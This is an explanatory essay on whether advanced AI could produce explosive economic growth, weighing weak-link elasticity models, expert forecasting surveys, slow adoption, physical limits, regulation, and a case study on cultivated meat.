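Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

When *a* and *b* are both 1, output is 1. If machines do ten times as much of the first half of the tasks, output rises to 1.82, and if they do a thousand times as much, it rises to 1.998. It never reaches 2, because 0.5/*b* stays the same. If machines take over 95 per cent of the tasks, the part that doesn't change is only 0.05, so the limit is 1/0.05, or 20.

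The table shows how many times larger output could become if machines supplied an unlimited amount of some tasks while the supply of the others stayed the same. For any other elasticity σ below one, this limit is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is the automated tasks' share of the economy's costs.

| Share of the economy automated without limit | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
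| 2% (about the size of software) | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third (Jones and Tonetti's figure for cognitive work) | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.26 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

With Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, free and unlimited cognitive work would make the economy only about 18 per cent larger. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 per cent. This result matches an elasticity of 0.2.

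### Is the elasticity really that low?

Jones and Tonetti's best evidence comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other things, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. But the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to about 3 per cent. This is what you would expect if computing is useful mainly in combination with things that didn't get cheaper.

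They also cite studies of how easily businesses replace workers with equipment. One review of many such estimates argues for an average elasticity of 0.3, and newer work finds values between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, because they also reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines.

Fifty million times as many transistors didn't make us 50 million times richer, which is good evidence about the machines we have had so far. But none of those computers could also do the rest of the job, so we have no data on what happens when machines can.

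The limits in the table also depend on the assumption that people stop contributing once machines take over their work. Suppose instead that they can all retrain for the remaining tasks, and that labour is the only input. If machines take half the tasks, the other half gets twice as many workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, output then rises fourfold instead of twofold. If machines take 95 per cent of the tasks, it rises 400-fold instead of 20-fold.

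Binder uses this against the weak-link argument. If people still have to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could help with the last one. That holds even if the economy needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. It assumes that workers can switch to the remaining task, though a former accountant may need some years to learn to rewire a house.

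A weak link can also limit what one person produces in their job. Economists call the strictest version of this idea the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use a version in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a worker does ten steps, each 90 per cent as well as possible, the result is only 35 per cent as good as it could be. If a machine then does nine of the steps perfectly, the result rises to 90 per cent, and improving the machine further achieves nothing. But the worker now has her whole day for the remaining step, so she may get better at it, and her pay can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so adding up the effects one task at a time gives the wrong answer.

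Jones and Tonetti's full simulations let workers move between tasks and include the research loop. In the first of two main cases, AI continues the automation of the past 70 years, and growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches about 6 per cent by 2030 and nearly 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In newer figures from a May 2026 talk by Jones, growth in the fast case reaches 13 per cent. He concludes that growth could explode, but gradually.

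One of the best-known models behind the sceptical view also leads to explosive growth if machines eventually take over every task. The authors call their numbers preliminary, and they measured past automation partly by asking ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over. They would probably not want anyone to treat 2060 as a firm forecast.

### The last few per cent

In this model, automating all tasks has a far greater effect than automating 95 per cent of them. If 5 per cent always need a person, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. An almost fully automated economy would be much richer than ours but would grow more slowly. If no task needs a person, output depends only on machines, which can make more machines, and the limit disappears. The limit remains for every share below 100 per cent, because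 1/(1 − s) is finite.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether, and when, machines will be able to do everything. Cunningham defines AGI as AI that can replace a human in any task, so if an O-ring bottleneck remains, we don't yet have AGI. He thinks economists who forecast modest effects are really forecasting that AGI is decades away, and he would like to know why they are so confident.

Jones and Tonetti name some tasks they think people will probably still do for several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that AI will beat humans by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks matter for growth. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent by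 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest case, and attributes almost all of the gap to a disagreement about when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects that around the end of this decade, while Jones's figures imply the 2040s or later.

Bayesian Investor argues that AI benchmark scores show a break with the old trend, and that progress will carry over from cognitive to physical tasks. He doesn't give enough support for the second claim. He mentions robots with promising dexterity, but a robot that can handle a shirt in a laboratory is still far from being able to rewire an old house.

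Other critics object to how Jones and Tonetti model progress. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that in their model a new idea helps with all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, if electricians became the bottleneck for the whole economy, anyone who could automate rewiring would make a fortune, so a lot of research would go into it. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment, and it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. All of them would probably make growth faster, but nobody can say by how much until someone builds that model.

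Fast growth may also be possible without automating every task. Jones and Tonetti are trying to explain total output, so they have to include services like kindergartens. Binder's machine economy needs mines, smelters, factories, power stations and builders, and it can keep doubling without automating kindergartens. He thinks this kind of growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

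Both could be right. If the number of coats, houses and robots doubles every year while a childminder can still look after only four toddlers, coats become very cheap and childcare becomes expensive by comparison. Most household spending might then go on people's time, and GDP could grow slowly even as the quantity of goods grew rapidly. Binder's measure is more useful for the woman who needs a coat, but if she also needs a childminder and wants a human one, Jones and Tonetti's is a better guide to her bills.

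### Land, energy and waiting

Full automation would end the shortage of workers, but other shortages would remain. As Conversable Economist says, AI won't create more land or natural resources. Cunningham agrees that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth. The useful questions are how soon they will do so and how rich everyone will be by then.

The elasticity of substitution would still matter after machines replaced human labour, because the same formula applies to anything else that is essential and fixed. Bayesian Investor says that it stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, but this is true only of labour. Suppose land accounts for 5 per cent of the economy's costs and nobody can make more of it. If the elasticity is one, as in the textbook formula, land hardly matters, and doubling everything else still raises output by 93 per cent. If the elasticity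 is 0.5, land caps output at 20 times its starting level, just as the last 5 per cent of tasks did.

A limit on how rich the world can get is compatible with explosive growth for a while. An economy that doubled every year would grow 20-fold in less than five years. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Even if growth stopped soon after that, daily life would have changed a great deal for most people.

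Mineral scarcity seems to be a weak objection over that range. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so if it became ten times as costly it would still take less than a tenth of the total. Binder admits that his main calculation ignores how raw materials get more expensive as people use up the best deposits. He thinks only oil would really run short, once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them that fast would severely damage the climate. At today's costs, an economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead would take closer to two years than one to double.

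Energy becomes a much tighter limit later. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth's surface at roughly 4,000 times that rate. If energy use doubled along with output every year, after twelve doublings it would require all of that sunlight, with solar panels covering every field and ocean. Better efficiency, nuclear power or industry in space would delay the limit somewhat, but annual doubling probably couldn't continue on Earth for much more than a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to physical limits rarely work out how much growth those limits allow. This rough calculation suggests that output could grow several thousandfold before energy supply put an end to annual doubling.

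The time experiments take is a different kind of limit, because it affects how fast technology improves. The economist Matt Clancy raised it in a debate with Besiroglu in 2023, along with regulation and the slow automation of tasks. If doctors need to know whether a drug is safe after five years, somebody has to take it for five years. A million AI scientists could run a thousand trials at once, but they would have to wait for one trial to finish before using its results to design the next. If a ten-year research programme consisted of two years of thinking and eight of waiting, even infinitely fast thinkers would finish it only 1.25 times as fast.

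Simulation could replace some of the waiting, and AI scientists might choose better experiments. These gains would probably vary a lot between fields. A programmer can test a new algorithm in an afternoon, but a farmer who breeds sheep for better wool has to wait for lambs to grow up. This objection therefore applies most to the research loop. It applies much less to Binder's annual doubling, which comes from building more copies of machines that already work.

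## What do economists expect, and why do the growth models say otherwise?

Most economists don't expect growth of that kind, even when they assume that AI will soon be better than people at most work. The best evidence is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed it. They took about eight hours on average, so they had time to consider their answers. But only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited took part, about one in forty, and only two of the economists came from the institute's list of Nobel laureates and other famous names.

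The institute asked people to forecast the American economy, first as they expected it to turn out and then under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI can top up an online grocery basket. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. They complete years' worth of research in days or months, write prize-worthy books and negotiate the contracts for them. A robot can walk into any home in the world, make the local hot drink, wash up and fix any plumbing problem that arises along the way. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person does today. The scenarios don't describe how widely people use AI.

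The table gives each group's average probability for the rapid scenario, its median forecasts of yearly growth in the late 2040s, and the share of adults who would be working or looking for work in 2050, all in per cent.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth expected | Growth if progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 55 |
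| AI experts | 16 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 54 |
| Superforecasters | 13 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 55 |
| Public | 18 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 58 |

The Forecasting Research Institute also gives a combined figure for economists and AI experts of around 4 per cent under rapid progress. About 62 per cent of American adults are in the labour force now. The economists expect that share to fall as the population ages, even without AI. Under rapid progress, they attribute about four percentage points of the fall, or some 10 million people, to AI.

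Over 25 years, annual growth of 2.5 per cent multiplies output by 1.9, growth of 3.5 per cent by 2.4, and growth of 30 per cent by about 700. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that rapid progress would make the American economy a quarter larger in 2050 than economists expect it to be anyway. The economy has grown by roughly the same proportion since 2016.

Ordinary households would gain less than the economy as a whole. Under rapid progress, the economists expect the median household to earn $100,000 a year in 2050, after inflation, about 24% more than the $80,610 it earned in 2023. They also expect Americans to rate their lives at 6.5 out of 10, slightly below the current 6.7.

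Individual forecasts vary widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts thought growth under rapid progress would be 10 per cent or more. Economists who build models differ even more widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71 per cent over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach growth of 18 per cent a year. Both could be right, because Acemoglu is estimating what AI will realistically do in the near future, while Korinek is working out what would follow from AGI.

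### Do they doubt the AI or the economics?

Even when told to suppose that very capable AI arrives by 2030, the economists surveyed expected growth of only 3.5 per cent. This counts against Cunningham's view that economists make modest forecasts because they doubt AI will become that capable.

The institute also measured how much of the spread in forecasts comes from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about its economic effects. Suppose two economists agree that rapid AI would raise growth from 2 to 4 per cent, but one gives it a 10 per cent chance and the other 50. Their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 3 per cent, and they differ only because the economists disagree about how likely rapid AI is. Two other economists could reach the same two forecasts if they agreed on a 10 per cent chance but disagreed about the economic effects, with one expecting rapid AI to bring 4 per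 cent growth and the other 12.

Real forecasters disagree about both, and each is also unsure. The institute fitted a curve to each person's range of forecasts, pooled the curves and split the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts. For the economists' forecasts of growth in the late 2040s, the parts were as follows, in per cent:

| | About which scenario will happen | About growth within a scenario |
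|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 5.0 | 75.3 |
| Disagreement between economists | 0.3 | 19.4 |

Most of the spread in the forecasts exists because each economist thinks a wide range of growth rates is possible, whatever happens with AI. Economists disagree with each other almost entirely about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. The institute concludes that they disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will come.

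This conclusion is weaker than it looks, since the 0.3 is small partly because the growth forecasts are modest. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. That 13-point gap in probability changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.2 percentage points if rapid AI adds 1.5 points to growth, but by 3.5 points if it adds 27. People who believed the explosive growth models could therefore give exactly the same probabilities as these economists and seem to disagree a great deal about AI.

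Two other features of the method matter less. The institute treated growth rates above 10 per cent as 10 per cent, which probably understates the disagreement about economics. The wording could also overstate it, because two people who pictured different robots when they read "rapid" would seem to disagree about economics when they disagreed about AI. The institute thinks this had little effect, because most people who departed from the description did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

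### Why are the forecasts so low?

Perhaps the economists noticed that, in the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most tasks but not all. In the weak-link models, that difference from full automation matters a great deal. The economists' forecasts imply an economy about 40 per cent larger in 2050 under rapid progress than under slow progress. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the formula in the last section gives a gain of that size if machines supply a little over half the economy's tasks without limit and the workers they replace don't move to the other tasks. If machines supply 95 per cent of the tasks, output could rise 3.6-fold.

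The median forecast therefore makes sense if automation is mostly complete by 2030 and then largely stops. Cunningham objects that the scenario describes 2030, which leaves another 20 years for further progress. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, which includes bottlenecks, growth reaches nearly 10 per cent by 2040. Bottlenecks can explain a forecast well below 30 per cent, but they don't easily explain one as low as 3.5 per cent.

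The economists themselves most often mentioned slow adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. This fits their forecasts for 2030 well. Even under rapid progress, they expect people to use generative AI in only 24 per cent of working hours by then, rising to 62 per cent in 2050.

But slow adoption should only delay fast growth. Under rapid progress, the economists expect growth of 3.3 per cent a year in the late 2020s and 3.5 per cent in the late 2040s, which shows little sign of the economy catching up. This may be partly because the survey covered growth only in those two periods, so an economist who expected a boom in the 2030s could not report it.

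Cunningham has a more general reply to the argument from slow adoption. Suppose AI doubles the economy's potential output every year, but adoption is so slow that closing half of any gap between actual and potential output takes 20 years. The gap would widen so fast that slow adoption would not hold growth down for long. Actual output would grow by 3 per cent in the first year, 10 per cent in the second and 36 per cent in the fourth.

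The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that firms that adopt AI early can expand without waiting for everyone else. A coat factory that could make a thousand times as many coats can't sell them if the port still takes a week to clear each container. The arithmetic also assumes that an economy that is still small can pay to build all the chips and robots needed to produce the potential output.

Regulation could also hold growth down. Cunningham replies that governments would then have to keep output further below its potential every year, while the rewards for evading the rules kept growing. This argument is more convincing for coats, which a factory in another country could make, than for surgery, which a government can reserve for licensed humans.

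Some people defend the modest forecasts by saying that AGI could either greatly increase GDP or destroy it, and that 3.5 per cent is a compromise between the two. The survey allowed for this by telling people to enter minus 100 per cent if human economic activity ceased. Cunningham replies that forecasters who believed this should have given much wider ranges, with a lower bottom end under rapid progress. Economists instead raised the bottom end. The typical economist saw a 10 per cent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 0.4 per cent, but under rapid progress saw the same chance that it would be below 1.0 per cent.

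His test can't detect a chance of disaster smaller than 10 per cent. But the compromise theory has another problem, because these forecasts are medians. Someone who expected 30 per cent growth with a one in five chance of collapse would still give a median fairly close to 30. The median would fall to ordinary levels only if the chance of disaster were about 50 per cent.

The remaining possible explanation is that respondents kept their forecasts too close to the past. The Forecasting Research Institute raises this possibility too, because the survey displayed past figures prominently next to the questions. It also reports that several economists doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. That is a sensible starting point, but the rapid scenario has no precedent either. An experiment could test this explanation by hiding the past figures from half the respondents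 and checking whether they forecast higher growth than the rest.

A different survey offers a rough substitute. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save, then put each person's answers into a growth model. The median result was growth of 5.3 per cent in the year before 2030, or about 3.7 per cent a year over the five years before 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public directly about growth over those five years, their median answer was 2.4 per cent.

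These were different people, and the later group had seen more of what AI can do. The model may also overstate growth. Still, the comparison suggests that people's beliefs about AI imply faster growth than they are willing to forecast.

### What the economy shows so far

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas set out four possible paths for American living standards up to 2050 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. On the first path, output per person keeps growing by about 1.9 per cent a year, as it has since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers. On the second, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for ten years, which leaves people about 3 per cent richer than on the first path. On the third, a benign singularity ends scarcity and living standards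 rise steeply. On the fourth, humans go extinct.

Wynne and Derr thought the second path more reasonable, and saw "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on the singularity or extinction. They took the figure of 0.3 points a year from the bottom of a range estimated by economists at Goldman Sachs. The middle estimate was 1.5 points a year, which would make people about 16 per cent richer after ten years. The chart shows nothing between a gain of 3 per cent and the end of scarcity, although most of the dispute over growth is about outcomes in that range.

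Korinek and colleagues fill part of that gap. They work for or with the research institute of Anthropic, which sells AI, and one of them, Charles Jones, also worked on the weak-link models. Their three scenarios for the American economy in 2030 include AI that does cognitive work but no advances in robots. They don't say how likely each scenario is. The figures are in per cent.

| Scenario | Tasks affected by AI | GDP compared with no AI | Growth in the year before 2030 | Unemployment |
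|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4 | +1.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Substantial | 12 | +8.3 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Extreme | 30 | +32 | 15.4 | 11.9 |

Growth in the extreme scenario is much faster than the economists expected under rapid progress, even though its AI can't do physical jobs such as mending a sink. Adoption accounts for much of the difference. In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 60 per cent of the tasks it could do, and in the substantial one, 40 per cent. The economists expected AI to help with only 24 per cent of working hours, which is a different measure but suggests much slower adoption. Growth in the substantial scenario averages about 3.6 per cent over five years, close to the 3.3 per cent the economists expected.

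Economists' forecasts and growth models differ little up to 2030 once they assume similar rates of adoption. They differ more over the following 20 years, which Korinek and colleagues don't model, largely because they leave out robots. Growth of 15 per cent probably wouldn't last without robots, since physical work would start to limit output.

The evidence so far fits any of their scenarios. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that American workers used generative AI for between 1.3 and 5.4 per cent of their working hours in late 2024. By September 2026 people were using AI far more, but Korinek and colleagues still describe its effects on the labour market as relatively muted.

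Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), cited by the Forecasting Research Institute, found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar falls in Denmark, but these were largely unrelated to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused them.

AI seems to make people faster at particular tasks. Korinek and colleagues, drawing on field trials and leading firms, report gains of roughly 35 to 57 per cent per task. Estimates based on people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, imply that they get about five times as much done. The lower figures are safer, because a conversation may leave out the time someone spends checking the answer and fitting it into the rest of the job. They also apply only to the tasks where people use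 AI. Productivity in the whole American economy grew by about 1.9 per cent a year in the five years to 2025, which is a normal rate.

There is even less evidence of the research loop. In the extreme scenario, growth in the stock of ideas rises only from 1.7 to 2.0 per cent a year by 2030. Physical experiments still hold research back, and new ideas take time to build up. But Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the ways better AI could speed up the automation of further research, and they regard their figure as a likely lower bound. We can't conclude from the small increase that the loop is weak, because the model excludes its most explosive forms.

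All three scenarios look much the same until 2027, and even the extreme one shows almost no effect before then. Wynne and Derr found little evidence for a singularity in 2025, and effects were muted in 2026, but neither result gives either side much support.

That should change fairly soon. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says we will learn in the next year or two how rapidly AI improves and spreads, and how much it raises productivity, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. Growth of 15 per cent would be hard to miss, but we would learn much less from a single year at 5 per cent, because the American economy grew by 4.7 per cent in 1999, during the dot-com boom.

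## Could laws, shops and habits stay the same while technology is transformed?

Economists most often explain their modest forecasts by saying that people will be slow to adopt AI. One of the most concrete debates about whether this is plausible is among animal advocates, many of whom hope AI will end factory farming by making cultivated meat cheap. Cultivated meat is grown from animal cells in a tank, without raising or killing an animal, and only a handful of products are on sale today. Some advocates expect that even if AI solved every technical problem, farm lobbies would keep the meat illegal in many places and shoppers elsewhere wouldn't buy it. Others think these advocates underestimate how much AI would change lobbies, laws and shoppers.

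### Would anyone buy the meat?

*Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* lists what would have to happen for cultivated meat to succeed. Whoever controls the AI would have to care about the problem, and the AI would have to solve the remaining science, such as how to grow a whole steak instead of mince. Companies would have to build the factories, regulators approve the product, governments lift their bans, and shoppers choose it.

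The science of cultivated meat looks like the easiest part for AI, but the factories would take longer. By one estimate, growing about 0.3 per cent of the world's meat this way in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times as much tank capacity as the whole pharmaceutical industry has now. Regulation may worry producers even more. When panellists at a 2026 conference had to pick one, most chose faster approval over a 100,000-litre tank or a huge fall in the cost of the liquid that feeds the cells.

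The post multiplies illustrative odds of success: 95 per cent for the science, 85 for manufacturing, 50 for regulators, 40 for politics and 70 for shoppers. The chance that all five go right is 11 per cent. A commenter objected that politics isn't a single attempt, because countries can impose bans and then reverse them. If a parliament has a 10 per cent chance of lifting its ban in any one year, it has an 88 per cent chance of doing so within 20 years. The 11 per cent therefore makes more sense as a guess about whether the meat will spread quickly than about whether it ever will.

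Shoppers may hold back cultivated meat for longer than politicians do. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* points out that AI would make ordinary meat cheaper too, since robots could run the farms and AI could help breeders. A millionaire who can buy a year's supply of animal meat for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25 will buy whichever she prefers. The post reports that only 13 per cent of consumers would prefer cultivated meat if it existed today. It gives cultivated meat an 80 per cent chance of being developed and, if it is, a 40 per cent chance of becoming the majority of meat, for an overall chance of 32 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger it answers, put the second figure at 70 per cent, which would raise the overall chance to 56 per cent.

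The 13 per cent figure is weak evidence, because hardly any of those consumers can have tasted the product. If it looked and tasted exactly like beef and came in the same packet, many people might not notice the difference. Lobbyists seem to understand this, and the European Union recently banned sellers of plant-based and cultivated products from using words such as "beef" and "chicken", though they may still say "burger".

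Dickens objects to people who predict that AI will revolutionise biology but that the farm lobby will carry on as before. He doesn't mind advocates who think AI is too unpredictable to plan for, or who expect it to take a long time. He argues that predicting no political change is still a prediction, even if people say they are setting politics aside only because it is hard to forecast. An AI that can do anything a person can do could also campaign, draft laws and advise ministers.

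Replying to a similar objection, the cultivated-meat post's author said that institutions and tastes might resist change "at least for a little while". For example, people might insist that a human make the final decision on food safety. But the author also accepts that most of the post's conclusions fail if superintelligence arrives soon after AGI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long AI would remain only as good as human experts.

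Some of today's laws, shops and habits would remain even after superintelligence. A commenter, Hazo, asked Dickens why people would stop wanting meat from farms if AI is safe and humans are still around and mostly unchanged. I think this is the best objection to Dickens's view, because an AI that does what people want will presumably get beef for people who want it, and could be very good at doing so.

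Other commenters doubted that the future would contain everything on Dickens's list. titotal imagined someone from 1965 learning that we carry immensely powerful computers in our pockets but have sent nobody further than the Moon. Hodz suggested that AI might replace programmers but not journalists, nurses or laboratory workers. Dickens thinks this is virtually impossible, because AI that was good at programming and mathematics would speed up AI research, which would soon produce AI that could do the other jobs. His argument is stronger for journalists than for nurses, since a robot nurse also needs hardware, which takes time to build and test.

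The two camps may have different future consumers in mind. A commenter on *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* says that the AI safety researchers they talk to mostly expect a good future to contain some biological humans, who would matter about as much as the Amish do today. People who chose a familiar daily life could then keep it, including shops, as the Amish have, but they would no longer run the civilisation around them.

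### The case for decades

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will transform the economy, but over decades. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet.

*AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI, whatever definition we use, would have no immediate effect on the economy, because a new technology has to go through several steps first. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, and people decide to use them. Then organisations, laws and customs have to adjust before most of the benefit arrives. A better model directly speeds up only the first step.

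Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

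The comparison with electricity is less convincing for superintelligence than for today's AI. People had to work out where to put electric motors in a factory, whereas a superintelligence could design the new layout itself, write the training manuals and perhaps run a rival factory that had never used the old methods.

Narayanan's evidence from software partly answers this. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, he divides most thinking work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and taking responsibility for it. AI now writes most code, but writing code is only the middle part, and the number of employed software engineers is still growing. If AI made the middle part instant and changed nothing else, an engineer could finish 1.5 times as many projects.

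Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Either AI has also taken over a good deal of the deciding and checking, or the amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, and probably both are true. Mounk suggests that new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start and need much less human judgement. They might not have to wait for old companies to change, but we don't yet know how many of them can succeed.

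The economist Tyler Cowen also expects people to be the bottleneck. In a keynote described in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he estimates that AI will raise annual growth by about half a percentage point, from roughly 2 per cent to 2.5. After 25 years, that would make the economy about 13 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. But Cowen also expects radical changes to jobs and status, with some of today's winners worse off, so a person's working life could change greatly even if growth rises only slightly.

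Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that this pattern would survive superintelligence. They regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, and decline to predict what comes after the advanced AI they describe. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said their framework is correct unless there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* explains why that exception matters. In the normal-technology picture, AI improves partly through feedback from users, so slow adoption slows progress. If a laboratory could build superintelligence in isolation, slow adoption wouldn't delay its development, though it might still delay its effect on shops.

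Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations change, but they criticise people who treat existing rules and professions as fixed. If AI designs drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, they want to ask how to make trials faster. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word for a view that machines may replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. The objection seems fair, since on this view a woman born in 2026 could see most of the laws and shops she grew up with disappear.

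### Twenty years to close half the gap

Cunningham thinks slow adoption couldn't hold growth down for long if potential output doubled every year. Even if closing half the gap between actual and potential output took 20 years, which he considers a very cautious reading of history, he says actual output would more than double in five years. Potential output would by then be 32 times its starting level.

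The conclusion depends on how he measures the gap between potential and actual output. If potential output is 32 and actual output is 1, the gap is 31. A 20-year half-life closes about 3.4 per cent of the gap each year, so the first year adds roughly 1 and doubles the economy. But we could also measure the gap in doublings, which is a logarithmic measure. The economy is then five doublings behind, and closing 3.4 per cent of that gap takes it about a sixth of a doubling forward, so output grows by only about an eighth in the first year.

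Both measures can describe firms that adopt technology at the same speed. Suppose one firm in 29, chosen at random, switches to the latest technology each year. If the firms' products can fully replace each other, their outputs add up, and Cunningham's measure is right. If the elasticity of substitution between the products is one, as in the textbook formula, the logarithmic measure is right. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firms that haven't switched limit total output even more. The table shows output in each case as a multiple of its starting level.

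| Years | Potential output | Outputs add up (gap in levels) | Elasticity of one (gap in logarithms) | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 49 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 50,000 | 48 | 1.9 |

With an elasticity of one, growth passes 30 per cent a year after about 14 years, so slow adoption delays explosive growth but does not prevent it. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth levels off at about 3.5 per cent a year for as long as firms keep switching at the same pace. This matches the economists' median forecast under rapid progress only by coincidence, but it shows that someone could expect potential output to double every year and still forecast 3.5 per cent growth without contradiction.

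Cunningham's measure also has the odd consequence that actual output lags potential by fewer years simply because technology is improving faster. The lag is about 23 years in an economy growing by 2 per cent a year, but only a little over four years when potential doubles every year. Under the logarithmic measure, the lag settles at about 29 years in both cases.

Different parts of the economy fit different columns. Coats would probably follow the first pattern, because one coat factory can replace another and a few firms with the latest machines could supply everybody. But more coats can't make up for a slow court or a shortage of nurses, so the woman might find cheap coats everywhere and still wait months for a judge to hear her case.

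All three columns assume that firms never speed up. Cunningham could reply that owners would hardly wait 29 years if switching made a firm a thousand times as productive. That is a good reply for firms that are free to switch, but where a law prevents switching, the people it protects also have more to lose each year, so they will lobby harder.

### Ways round the rules

Reformers can sometimes avoid slow institutions by building somewhere else. Newman's story in Second Thoughts gives an extreme example. In 2055 a company or country spends a trillion dollars landing ten thousand robots on Ceres, an asteroid 587 miles across. Nobody lives there, so the project needs no building permits and puts nobody out of work. Each year the robots build enough equipment to double their numbers, so by 2065 there are about 10 million of them. Better technology then cuts the doubling time to six months, and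 by 2075 there are ten trillion robots, along with ten trillion digital minds doing research.

The doublings are correct, and the story shows how a rule that covers the whole Earth could still fail to limit production. But the first ten thousand robots have to leave Earth, and a government could refuse the launch licence or cut off the chips. Newman says he is assuming "we don't stop the train". The story also has little bearing on shops, because someone would have to bring the robots' inventions back through customs before they could change what people eat or wear.

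Special economic zones are a less exotic way around regulation. In 1980 China let Shenzhen, then a small town and some farmland next to Hong Kong, trade with foreign companies under rules that didn't apply in most of the country. By official figures, its economy grew by about 20 per cent a year for the next four decades. Much of that growth came from millions of workers moving in, and robots could arrive faster. But the Chinese state still controlled Shenzhen and could have closed the zone. Cunningham mentions secession as another possibility if regulation becomes costly enough, though a region that tried it would face military opposition.

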